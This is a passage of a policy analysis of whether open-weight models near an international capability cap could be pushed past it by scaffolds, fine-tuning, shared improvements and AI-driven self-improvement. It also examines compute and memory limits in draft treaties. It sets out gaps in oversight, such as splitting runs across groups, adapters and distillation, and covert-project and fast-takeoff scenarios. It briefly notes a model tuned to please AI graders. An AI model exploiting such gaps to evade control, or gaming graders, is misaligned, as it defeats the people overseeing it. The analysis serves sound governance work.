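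Other scaffolds give the model capabilities it did not have before. In one of ARC Prize's experiments, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code while it played. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle fights and predict the patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, reported a score of 99.95% for the closed model Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's official test. The two runs may have used different games, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

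### A system that rewrote its own scaffold

People wrote most of these scaffolds, but a model can write them too. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with a simple programming agent that ran on the closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. They let the agent rewrite its own code 80 times while the model's weights stayed fixed.

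In each round, the program chose an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that scored well and had few descendants. The chosen agent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed one new feature and wrote it into its code. The new version then attempted 10 programming tasks, and up to 200 if it did well. Any version that could still edit code went into the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a weak version sometimes led to a strong one later.

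The best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python projects, up from 20% at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes, which a human engineer might have made, let the agent view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best one. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent do all the rewriting, the gains tapered off quickly, so the improved agents seem to have been better at making improvements.

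The process didn't produce runaway improvement. It took about two weeks on SWE-bench and cost a good deal in model fees, and the resulting agent matched the best verified open-source agent of the time but not the best closed ones. Zhang and colleagues also note that the fixed model limits what the scaffold can achieve. Later systems loosen some of the other limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools during a task, so it doesn't need a long search beforehand.

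The improved scaffold also worked with other models, which is the finding that matters most for released weights. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% and the improved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. A scaffold is ordinary code, and Zhang and colleagues published theirs. During a stop of several years, people could keep improving scaffolds with any models they liked, then apply them to a near-ceiling model released at the start.

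### Do results from closed models carry over?

All the Astra, Claude and Gemini results above come from closed models. Technically, the same methods should work with open weights, because a scaffold only exchanges text with the model. One advantage of running a downloaded model is that the user can read, save and edit all of its reasoning. OpenAI's customers can have a model's private reasoning retained, but they can't read it, and OpenAI could withdraw the setting.

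It is less certain that the gains would be as large, because the same scaffold added 40 points to one model and 10 to another. Davidson and colleagues note that many techniques work only once a model is large enough. An open-weight model whose developer never trained it to use long summaries of its own work might also gain less from compaction than Astra did. But a near-ceiling model would be more capable than any model tested here, so a lack of basic ability would be less likely to limit its gains.

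The winning systems in ARC Prize's yearly competition are all open source and run offline, so any model inside them must have downloadable weights. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the previous year's winner scored 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle. On ARC-AGI-3, the best system in 2026 scored 72.56%. For comparison, the October version of the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3.

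The competition uses different puzzles from those used to test commercial models, and competitors build their systems for this one purpose. Some of the gain comes from adapting to each puzzle during the test, which can involve training. The results are good evidence that outsiders can get far more from freely available models on a narrow task than a plain test shows, but they don't show a gain in general ability.

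The earlier experiments with gpt-oss-120b gave mixed results. Without further training, repeated attempts were enough to set a record in mathematics but not to write competitive chip programs, and search barely improved the model's hacking. Search seems to help most when the model already produces a good answer occasionally and something outside the model can recognise it.

### Where the gains stop

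Developers see which scaffolds work and then train the next model to do the same thing unaided, as they did with step-by-step reasoning. They may eventually do this with today's methods for memory and planning. If they do so before a near-ceiling model comes out, a regulator's test of that model will already include most of the benefit, and outsiders will have less to add. The Darwin Gödel Machine results are a reason not to rely on this, because the newer Claude model was no better than the old one with the simple agent and gained more than the old one from the improved scaffold. Under a fixed cap, nobody would be allowed to build a much stronger successor to overtake the scaffolded model, as Claude Fable 5 overtook Poetiq's scaffolded model.

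A lack of reliable checks is a more lasting obstacle. A program can tell whether code passes its tests or a puzzle is solved, but few people would trust one to judge a legal strategy or a five-year research plan. Without a check, extra attempts only give the scaffold more answers to choose between. Even a fairly good checker can fail when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model is right in 1% of attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Of every 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so only about 17% of accepted answers are right, however many attempts the model makes.

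When another model does the checking, a high rating may not mean the user got what they wanted. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The large gains on these games are therefore weak evidence of similar gains on work with unclear goals.

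Compute limits how widely people can use the more demanding methods. For the model from the first section, with 100 billion weights, a task that needs a million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A scaffold that uses 80 times as much, as LATS did, raises this to 1.6 × 10¹⁹, which is still less than 1/300,000 of the pretraining compute. But a project that ran a million such tasks would use nearly three times the pretraining compute. Adding compute also brings smaller and smaller gains. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as models think for longer.

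A covert project would reach this limit sooner than a legal one. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training and then run on a cluster of only a few. That is enough for one hard problem at a time, but a whole research programme would need many more chips. Barnett suggests that large-scale use might be possible only on clusters that inspectors already watch. This limit does not apply to methods like retained reasoning, which made Astra better and cheaper to run.

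### The cap has to name a setup

If a government capped models at 80% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra would be legal in the standard setup and illegal in the adapted one, though both scores would be correct. A cap that specifies only a score therefore doesn't define what it forbids. It would also have to state which tools the model may use, how it keeps its memory, how many attempts it gets, who or what chooses among them, and how much the whole run may cost.

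ARC Prize keeps a standard setup to compare companies' models on equal terms, and it now reports both scores. To enforce a cap, however, testers would need to know the best result that a competent, well-funded group could get, so they would have to try many scaffolds and count the highest score.

Counting the highest score can overstate a model's ability, because a scaffold can contain part of the answer. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rules out scaffolds built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. A regulator could enforce a similar rule by making testers finish their scaffolds before they see the tasks. But a covert project that wants to design faster chips would build a scaffold specifically for that task, so regulators would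 also need separate tests, with specialised scaffolds, for the few abilities that worry them most.

With a closed model, a regulator can approve the model and its scaffold together and require a new test when the company changes either. Published weights can be run with any scaffold, including those invented after the pre-release test. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start below the level of ability known to be dangerous. They could not say how wide the buffer should be, because nobody knew how far the gains from different techniques would add up or whether they would grow with larger models. If a scaffold invented during the stop gave a compute-equivalent gain of ten across general abilities, as LATS did on one programming test, a released model would have to be trained with less than a tenth of the compute that would otherwise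 reach the cap.

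## Could many independent developers together carry a released model past the cap?

Many small improvements could carry a released model past the cap. One team out of hundreds might get lucky, or each team might build on what the others publish. How likely this is depends mostly on whether the teams face the same obstacles and whether their improvements overlap, and there is little evidence on either. The larger danger is a released model good enough to do AI research by itself. A state with hidden chips might well use such a model to exceed the cap, while groups with only a few chips probably could not.

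### Two hundred teams

Many people work with open models. The code-sharing site GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier, according to CFG's *Beyond the binary*. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with their safety training removed. Few of these projects try to make a model more capable, so the number that could threaten a cap is much smaller.

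Suppose a developer publishes a model just below the cap, and 200 teams spend a year trying to push it past the cap, each with a 1% chance of success. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

The result is very different if the teams share an obstacle. In every row below, each team still has a 1% chance of success, and the expected number of successful teams is still two.

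| What decides success | Chance that at least one team succeeds |
|---|---|
| Each team's own skill and luck | 87% |
| An obstacle that is 90% likely to stop everyone; without it, each team has a 10% chance | 10% |
| An obstacle that is 99% likely to stop everyone; without it, every team succeeds | 1% |

Teams that start from the same weights probably share obstacles. The model may be too small for the task, there may be too few problems whose answers a program can check, or nobody may have enough chips. But a new method may overcome an obstacle that stopped all the earlier ones. OpenAI barely improved gpt-oss-120b's hacking ability, yet a later training method improved the same model's results far more on single problems in other fields.

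The 87% also depends heavily on the 1% figure, which is invented. With a 0.1% chance per team, the probability of at least one success in a year falls to 18%. But a stop lasts for years, and if the teams get a fresh and independent chance each year, the probability rises to 63% over five years. A regulator has no practical way to tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance before release.

### Improvements that build on each other

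Developers rarely start from scratch. For example, DeepSeek improved a model from Alibaba, and Skywork then improved DeepSeek's version. No team had to do all the work or agree to cooperate with the others.

Suppose a released model has one-twelfth of the effective compute the cap allows. One team publishes a fine-tuned version with a compute-equivalent gain of three. Another publishes a set of training problems with a gain of five, and a third writes a scaffold with a gain of two. None of these gains is enough to reach the cap alone. If they are independent, they multiply to 30, and anyone who combines them has a model at 2.5 times the cap.

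The improvements might overlap, however. If the fine-tuning and the training problems both teach the model to check its own work, together they may be worth only five. The scaffold would raise that to ten, which is still under the cap. If all three fix the same weakness, the total may stay at five. Overlap is likely when many people work on the most obvious weaknesses of a popular model. Improvements can also reinforce each other, and the total could then exceed 30. For example, a newer Claude model gained more from the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold than the older one did.

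The total gain also depends on whether improvements shrink over time. If developers add 20% to a model's effective compute every three months for five years, the total gain is a factor of 38. If each gain is a tenth smaller than the one before (20%, then 18%, then 16.2%), the total is only about a factor of five. A safety margin of a factor of ten would be enough in the second case but far too small in the first, and the first year of data would hardly distinguish the two.

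Improvements build up this way only if people can see each other's work, and under Plan A they could see nearly all of it. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes the rule as letting everyone see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment an AI researcher can run. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under this rule. The estimate falls to about 47% if governments filtered what left the laboratories, and to about 14% if they tried to keep the algorithms secret. The AI Futures Project accepts the highest figure because it considers bad regulation more dangerous than covert projects and thinks public research would lead to better regulation.

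Plan A tries to limit which improvements others can use. Its regulators would have companies improve their models mainly by using more training compute. When companies improve their methods, regulators would favour improvements that are hard to pass on, such as huge libraries of training problems or techniques that work only at large scale. This should help against people with few chips. It would help less against a new kind of algorithm simple enough to describe in a paper. Plan A acknowledges that such an algorithm would go straight to any covert projects and that this could not be undone.

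Open collaboration has one advantage for a regulator, who can download and test the popular modified versions. Inspectors could then warn that a series of public improvements was approaching the cap, though they couldn't recall the versions already released. A covert project would use every public improvement without publishing its own, so this testing would miss its work.

### When the model does the research

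So far people have done the improving, but a model near the cap could do it too. It would propose a change to a training method, write the code, test the change on a small model, read the results and decide what to try next. When a change worked, the project would use it to train the model further or to build a successor, which would then carry out the next round. People call this recursive self-improvement. It leads to an intelligence explosion if each round makes the next one faster, but it slows down if each round is sufficiently harder than the last.

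Ten thousand copies of a model have the same weights and therefore much the same blind spots, so they are not equivalent to ten thousand independent teams, and the calculation that gave 87% would be misleading for them. Their advantage is that they work continuously and can pass on everything they learn.

This danger is the main reason Plan A would open the algorithms but keep frontier weights closed. The AI Futures Project argues that covert projects could use published weights to attempt an intelligence explosion, which would probably be very fast once they had a capable enough model. In its default forecast, only two months separate top-expert-dominating AI from superintelligence. A covert project would normally have to build AI at the top-expert level itself before starting those two months, but if someone had published such a model, the project could download it and start at once.

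The plan treats algorithms and weights differently partly because algorithms are harder to contain. A researcher can memorise an algorithm and walk out of a guarded building with it, which is impossible with a trillion weights. One of the plan's authors has explained that algorithms spread to covert projects while compute does not, so the plan lets legal compute grow and holds back new algorithms. A legal model can then be far ahead of anything a covert project could train with the same methods. Publishing the model's weights would remove that lead, because anyone could then copy what the compute produced.

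The scenario applies the same reasoning to the models people are allowed to use. AI systems that do AI research run only in special data centres under the strictest controls, and the governments in the deal want publicly released AIs to be bad at AI research. The plan's other reason for keeping weights closed is to prevent misuse, especially the design of biological weapons, which are very hard to defend against.

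Plan A says that leaked weights would greatly speed up covert projects but would not necessarily be fatal to the plan, and that keeping weights secure will probably be necessary once AIs match top human experts. In reply to a critic, an author from the AI Futures Project wrote that Plan A "would still work OK without the open-weights ban", meaning that it would still be better than the alternatives anyone has proposed. That is a low standard for a cap, since a plan can meet it and still fail to keep everyone below the cap.

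### The limit set by chips

danielms argues that open models are not about to improve themselves, and gives two reasons. Current open models are not intelligent enough and can't work for long enough without help. And laboratories outside the frontier couldn't use them this way anyway, because training and research need "tons of compute".

A near-ceiling model under Plan A would be nearly as good as the best human experts, so the first reason would not apply to it. The argument therefore depends on compute.

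AI research needs compute because researchers have to test their ideas. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so they repeat promising experiments at larger and larger sizes. Suppose a group has 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a unit of compute. Each can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in training, and perhaps a quarter of that when generating text. The group could run about 10,000 copies of the 100-billion-weight model from the first section at 50 tokens a second each, but pretraining one new model of that size would occupy all the chips for about six months. The copies could work as researchers, but the group would have almost no compute for their large experiments.

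How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. The pace of research depends on the amount of research labour, *L*, and the amount of compute for experiments, *C*, both equal to 1 at the start. If labour and compute replace each other fairly easily, the pace might be √(*LC*). If each is of little use without the other, it might be 2*LC*/(*L* + *C*). With compute fixed and a hundred times as much labour, the first formula gives a tenfold increase in pace, and the second gives slightly less than a twofold one. With ten thousand times as much labour, the first gives a hundredfold increase, while the second still gives slightly less than a twofold one. Economists have only patchy data on which formula better describes AI research.

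The disagreement over speed is correspondingly large. Plan A forecasts two months between top-expert AI and superintelligence, while a post that danielms cites on the need for compute has "twenty years from RSI to takeoff" in its title (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, similarly argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. He also expects two or perhaps three laboratories to hold both the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce general superintelligence.

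A cap can fail without a fast takeoff or a superintelligence, though. A project that starts just below the cap needs only a small gain in ability to pass it, and may have five or ten years to do so. Even if Lambert is right that progress will be gradual, a covert project might still exceed the cap.

Smaller groups also lack good training problems. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion a year that hires experts to build simulated work tasks, which frontier laboratories buy by the thousand. A hobbyist can't afford this. But the essay also argues that AI agents are starting to speed up every part of building these tasks, so a group with a model near the cap might make many of the problems itself, at least in programming and mathematics.

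Two hundred small teams would not overcome the shortage of chips just by sharing their results. If each had 100 chips, they could together run many small experiments, but no single team could test a promising idea at the size of a frontier model.

### Who has enough chips?

The compute argument applies best to hobbyists, universities and small companies, but Plan A focuses mainly on states. Plan A estimates that a well-run Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. The median in its model was the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before accounting for the chance that inspectors would find them. That many chips could repeat the six-month training run described above in about three hours.

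*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* argues that governments, which have computing resources and skilled hackers, might make full use of open models if they feared a permanent loss of power. It adds that open models may be much riskier if progress at the frontier slows.

Fewer chips would still slow a covert project. The two-month forecast presumably describes a leading developer with a large legal supply of chips. The table shows how long the same progress would take with fewer, under two simple assumptions.

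| Chips, compared with the leading developer | If pace falls with the square root of compute | If pace falls in proportion to compute |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 months | 2 months |
| A tenth | 6 months | 20 months |
| A hundredth | 20 months | 17 years |
| A thousandth | 5 years | 167 years |

Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute works about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of the compute ratio. This relationship may not hold for a hundredfold difference, especially if some experiments are impossible below a certain size. If the leading developer had a tenth of the world's compute, a covert project with 1% of the world's compute would be in the second row, and it could finish well within a five-year stop on either assumption. Plan A estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade with hidden chips alone, so published weights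 at the top-expert level could save it most of that time.

The post that danielms cites suggests that the leading developer would need twenty years to reach superintelligence. If so, a covert project with far fewer chips would need much longer than the stop lasts, though it might still get slightly past the cap during the stop.

Data on released models provide some evidence against the widening gap that danielms describes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to the length of tasks that models can complete. This length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, with open models about 4.4 months behind. The data don't include the internal models that danielms has in mind, so both claims could be true.

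### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best recent evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

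The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance, and the assistance would speed it up by a factor of about 1.7.

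Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The day after that essay appeared, the AI Futures Project published an update saying that the intelligence explosion now looked likely in 2027.

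Readers have several reasons to be cautious about METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) says that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public, and that METR has close ties to the industry. METR says it took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. A company about to sell shares has an obvious interest in appearing to accelerate. The same point is made by invertedpassion, who nevertheless accepts that a crude kind of self-improvement has begun.

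Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't settle the argument about chips. It concerns AI assistance at Anthropic, which has some of the largest computing resources in the world and can run very large experiments. We can't infer from it how much the same assistance would help a project with a hundredth of the chips. An acceleration of about two times is also consistent with both formulas for research pace given above. A fivefold acceleration with little growth in research compute would be much harder to reconcile with the idea that experiments limit the pace of research.

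Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which suggests that part of its own speed comes from knowing how to organise AI research with AI. Someone who downloaded its weights would not get this knowledge. In today's secretive industry, lacking it would slow a covert project down, but Plan A would require companies to publish most of it.

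METR also looked at how near current models are to the dangerous level. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Another METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that the abilities relevant to AI research of models that the public can use are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Models at the top-expert level will presumably be better researchers still, and a regulator may find it hard to tell how much better before a developer publishes one.

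### What each side needs to be true

The concern in Plan A is justified if three conditions hold. The released model must be able to run a research programme, including choosing which experiments to use the chips for, because a model that only writes code quickly would still need expert human direction. Results from small experiments must usually carry over to larger models. And a covert project must have roughly 1% of the world's AI compute and keep it hidden for a year or more.

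danielms's argument protects a cap only if important advances need experiments at close to the full size of a frontier model. This must stay true throughout the stop, even as researchers keep publishing methods that need less compute. It also requires that nobody outside the inspected data centres has enough chips for such experiments, so inspectors must find nearly all the chips. The argument is about frontier progress, and slightly improving a model already near the cap may take much less compute than building its successor from scratch.

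For most people who would download a model near the cap, danielms is probably right. They could use the model as a researcher but could not test its best ideas, and sharing their results would only partly make up for that. The argument is much weaker for a state with a million hidden chips, and in that case Plan A's reasons for keeping the weights closed are convincing, even if its two-month forecast is far too short.

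A developer could reduce this uncertainty before releasing the model. It could give three groups of copies the same research problem, one with a full set of chips, one with a tenth as many and one with a hundredth as many, and measure how much progress each group made in the same time. If progress fell nearly in proportion to the number of chips, small groups would pose little danger and governments could concentrate on finding hidden clusters. If progress fell much more slowly, the margin would need to be wide enough to cover whatever the model could discover about improving itself.

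## Would limits on computing power catch these improvements?

Limits on training compute would catch only the improvements to a released model that use the most compute. Four of the main proposals for an international agreement set numerical limits, but only one sets a limit for post-training, and most of the techniques described so far use too little compute to reach that limit. Scaffolds use no training compute. The limits would still stop very large training runs on published weights, as long as inspectors could find the chips.

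### The thresholds in the main proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling advanced AI through its hardware. Four focus on inspection methods and don't specify a threshold. The table shows the other four, which include *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025). Some of the limits apply to the speed of a cluster, and the table converts these to numbers of H100 chips, which can each do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

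| Proposal | Training ban (FLOP) | Approval or monitoring from (FLOP) | Limit on post-training | Largest unregulated cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | Ban above 10²³ FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None given | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence for changes that add capability | About 100 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | None given | About 1,000 H100s |

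The highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. Their limit would ban training such a model again, while a limit of 10²⁷ would allow a run 200 times larger. The 10²⁵ figure is less firm than it looks in the table. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions it as an example of the ceilings that regulatory proposals use, and says that crossing it would bring closer scrutiny.

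A ban on training runs above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP might also apply to post-training runs of that size, but outsiders wouldn't need a run that large to improve an open-weight model. Pretraining the 100-billion-weight model from the first section on another 500 billion tokens would take 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thirtieth of the lower limit.

*A Narrow Path* would instead require a licence for modifications that make a model more capable, however much compute they use. In principle, this covers the low-compute techniques that a FLOP limit misses. But the authority would have to learn that someone had improved a downloaded model, which it can't do by counting chips.

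### MIRI's draft agreement

Only the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets a numerical limit on post-training. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. It counts all further training of models that existed before the agreement as post-training, so the lower limit would apply to anyone who downloads one of today's open-weight models and trains it.

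An organisation needs permission for any training run above 10²² FLOP, and must first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques from an approved list. The agreement's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, test the finished model, and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP don't need permission or have to be reported.

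Scher and colleagues say the post-training limit is a response to open weights. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many. According to the draft's commentary, governments can't stop people from running those published models, but they can prevent large modifications.

A separate rule requires any cluster with more computing speed or chip memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Smaller clusters can stay where they are, but their owners are not allowed to link them to get around the limit.

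### What fits under the limits

Nobody would watch what people do with 16 chips, so the draft relies on small clusters being slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to do 10²² FLOP and two years to do 10²⁴, which they consider somewhat impractical. But someone who starts from published weights can break the agreement much sooner. At the same speed, 16 chips reach the post-training limit of 10²³ in ten weeks. (The calculation assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed, which the draft calls optimistic. At the slower speed assumed in the previous section, ten weeks becomes six months, which is still short compared with a stop of five to ten years.)

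Continuing past ten weeks would be illegal, but most of the improvements in the earlier sections need much less. The table applies the draft's limits to them, using its figure for the speed of 16 H100s.

| Improvement | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Status under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on 1,000 examples | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 26 minutes | No permission needed |
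| Searching for a way to merge 100-billion-weight models | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 26 minutes | No permission needed |
| Training an adapter for one research problem, for $500 | Under 10²¹ | Under a day | No permission needed |
| Distilling R1 into a 32-billion-weight model | Under 3 × 10²¹ | 2 days | No permission needed |
| Reinforcement learning on a 100-billion-weight model, 1 million attempts | 8 × 10²¹ | 6 days | No permission needed |
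| The same, 10 million attempts | 8 × 10²² | 8 weeks | Permission needed |
| More pretraining of that model, 500 billion tokens | 3 × 10²³ | 7 months | Banned |
| Reinforcement learning on that model, 100 million attempts | 8 × 10²³ | 19 months | Banned |
| Adding tools, memory or search | No training | None | Outside the FLOP limits |

The estimated times for reinforcement learning are too short, because chips generate text more slowly than they train on it. Even if the true times are five times longer, a million attempts would take only a month.

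The first row shows the experiment in which Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a model's score in a mathematics competition. They used 16 H100s, the same number that the draft leaves unmonitored. Governments would have to lower the threshold from 10²² FLOP to about 10¹⁹ to require permission for a run of that size.

Compute limits catch more of these improvements when the model is larger. The open-weight Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, according to *Kimi K3*, a summary by its developer, Moonshot AI. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, 10²² FLOP would allow about 1.2 million reinforcement-learning attempts, and 10²³ would allow 12 million. A model near the cap that used ten times as many weights per token would get a tenth as many attempts from the same compute. If models near the cap are very large, a fixed limit could therefore rule out a good deal of reinforcement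 learning. It would do little to stop fine-tuning on a small set of well-chosen examples, which would still take only about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP on a model that size.

The draft's limits apply to each run separately. Its definition of a training run includes "iterative self-play or curriculum training", so a group that split one long programme into weekly stages would probably still be breaking the rules. The definition doesn't cover cases where one group publishes an improved model and another continues from there. Ten groups could each add just under 10²² FLOP, for a total of nearly 10²³, without any of them having to tell an inspector.

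Distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers, raises a similar problem. The student's training counts as a training run, but generating the answers does not, and the draft allows it. This matters little for R1's students, because generating the answers took less compute than training on them. It would matter more if a developer used a huge amount of compute to find good solutions and then trained a model on the few best ones.

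Scher and colleagues recognise that an old model can improve without further training. They want the technical body to watch for new prompting methods and use what it learns to revise the thresholds. Lower thresholds would make new models harder to build, but a better scaffold would still work on models already published.

### Why training needs more memory than running

The draft also limits memory, which catches some improvements that the FLOP limits miss. The largest unmonitored cluster, sixteen H100s, has 1.28 terabytes (TB) of memory. To run a model at full speed, its user has to fit the weights into that memory, along with some working space for the text. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 TB (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so the largest open-weight models no longer fit on such a cluster.

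Training takes far more memory because the computer must store extra numbers for each weight. In a common arrangement, it stores the weight itself (2 bytes), the direction in which to adjust it (2 bytes), a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes) and two running averages of earlier adjustments (8 bytes). The total is 16 bytes per weight, compared with about half a byte in Kimi K3's published files. The next table applies both figures to several open-weight models. The sizes of the second and third models come from *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*.

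| Model | Weights | Memory to run it | Memory to train every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 45 TB |
| DeepSeek's largest | 1.6 trillion | 0.9 TB | 26 TB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 0.56 TB | 16 TB |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 0.07 TB | 1.9 TB |
| A 32-billion-weight model | 32 billion | 0.02 TB | 0.5 TB |

Sixteen H100s could run all of these models except Kimi K3, but could fully train only the smallest. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) similarly estimates that one site within the memory limit could train a model with at most about 91 billion weights, though it could run a much larger one.

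Adapters weaken this protection because training one takes little more memory than running the model. A group with 16 H100s could therefore train an adapter for Kimi K2.6, although training the whole model would require the memory of about 200 chips.

Kimi K3's size also gives only limited protection. Storing each weight in three bits would shrink the model to about 1.05 TB, which would fit on a small cluster, probably with some loss of ability. People could also distil it into a smaller model. A memory limit would therefore make a very large near-ceiling model harder to use on a small cluster, and much harder to retrain there, but it wouldn't entirely keep the model's abilities off small clusters.

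### After release, governments would have to control running as well

MIRI's draft lets people run existing models freely, which is reasonable if none of them is dangerous. Scher and colleagues set their limits low, hoping to stop development before anyone builds a dangerous model. They acknowledge that if one were built, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would need more invasive measures than theirs. Plan A's ceiling is much higher, and models just below it would be nearly as capable as the best human experts. A government that used MIRI's FLOP limits for Plan A could therefore no longer assume that existing models are safe to run freely, and the limits are sufficient only under that assumption.

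Barnett, a co-author of the MIRI draft, examined this problem in August 2026. The analysis covers any AI system that could cause a catastrophe, could substantially help build a system that would, or could be modified to do either. A model able to automate much of AI research is included even if it is otherwise harmless, so most models near the ceiling would probably qualify.

Barnett argues that once such a model exists, inspectors have to monitor what people run on chips as well as what they train. They could look for forbidden work, such as AI research or weapons design, or check that chips run only approved models. Either way, governments would have to inspect every cluster that could run the model, including small ones. If the weights are public and the model fits on an unmonitored cluster, preventing its use may be effectively impossible.

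Even if a developer had never published the model, it could not prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy. Training a large model normally puts copies on many different chips, and engineers save earlier versions as they go. The weights of the top open models take up around 1 TB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and considers the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. If a developer shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might stop the weights spreading further but could hardly confirm that nobody had made another copy.

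This argument depends partly on the size of future models. Barnett thinks a dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster, because frontier models are fairly small. But Kimi K3 is already slightly too large for 16 H100s, so a model at the top-expert level might not fit on such a cluster. The cluster limit would also restrict how many copies a small group could run at once. However, the limit would have to remain effective throughout the stop, while people found ways to get the same ability from smaller models.

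### Europe's rule for modified models

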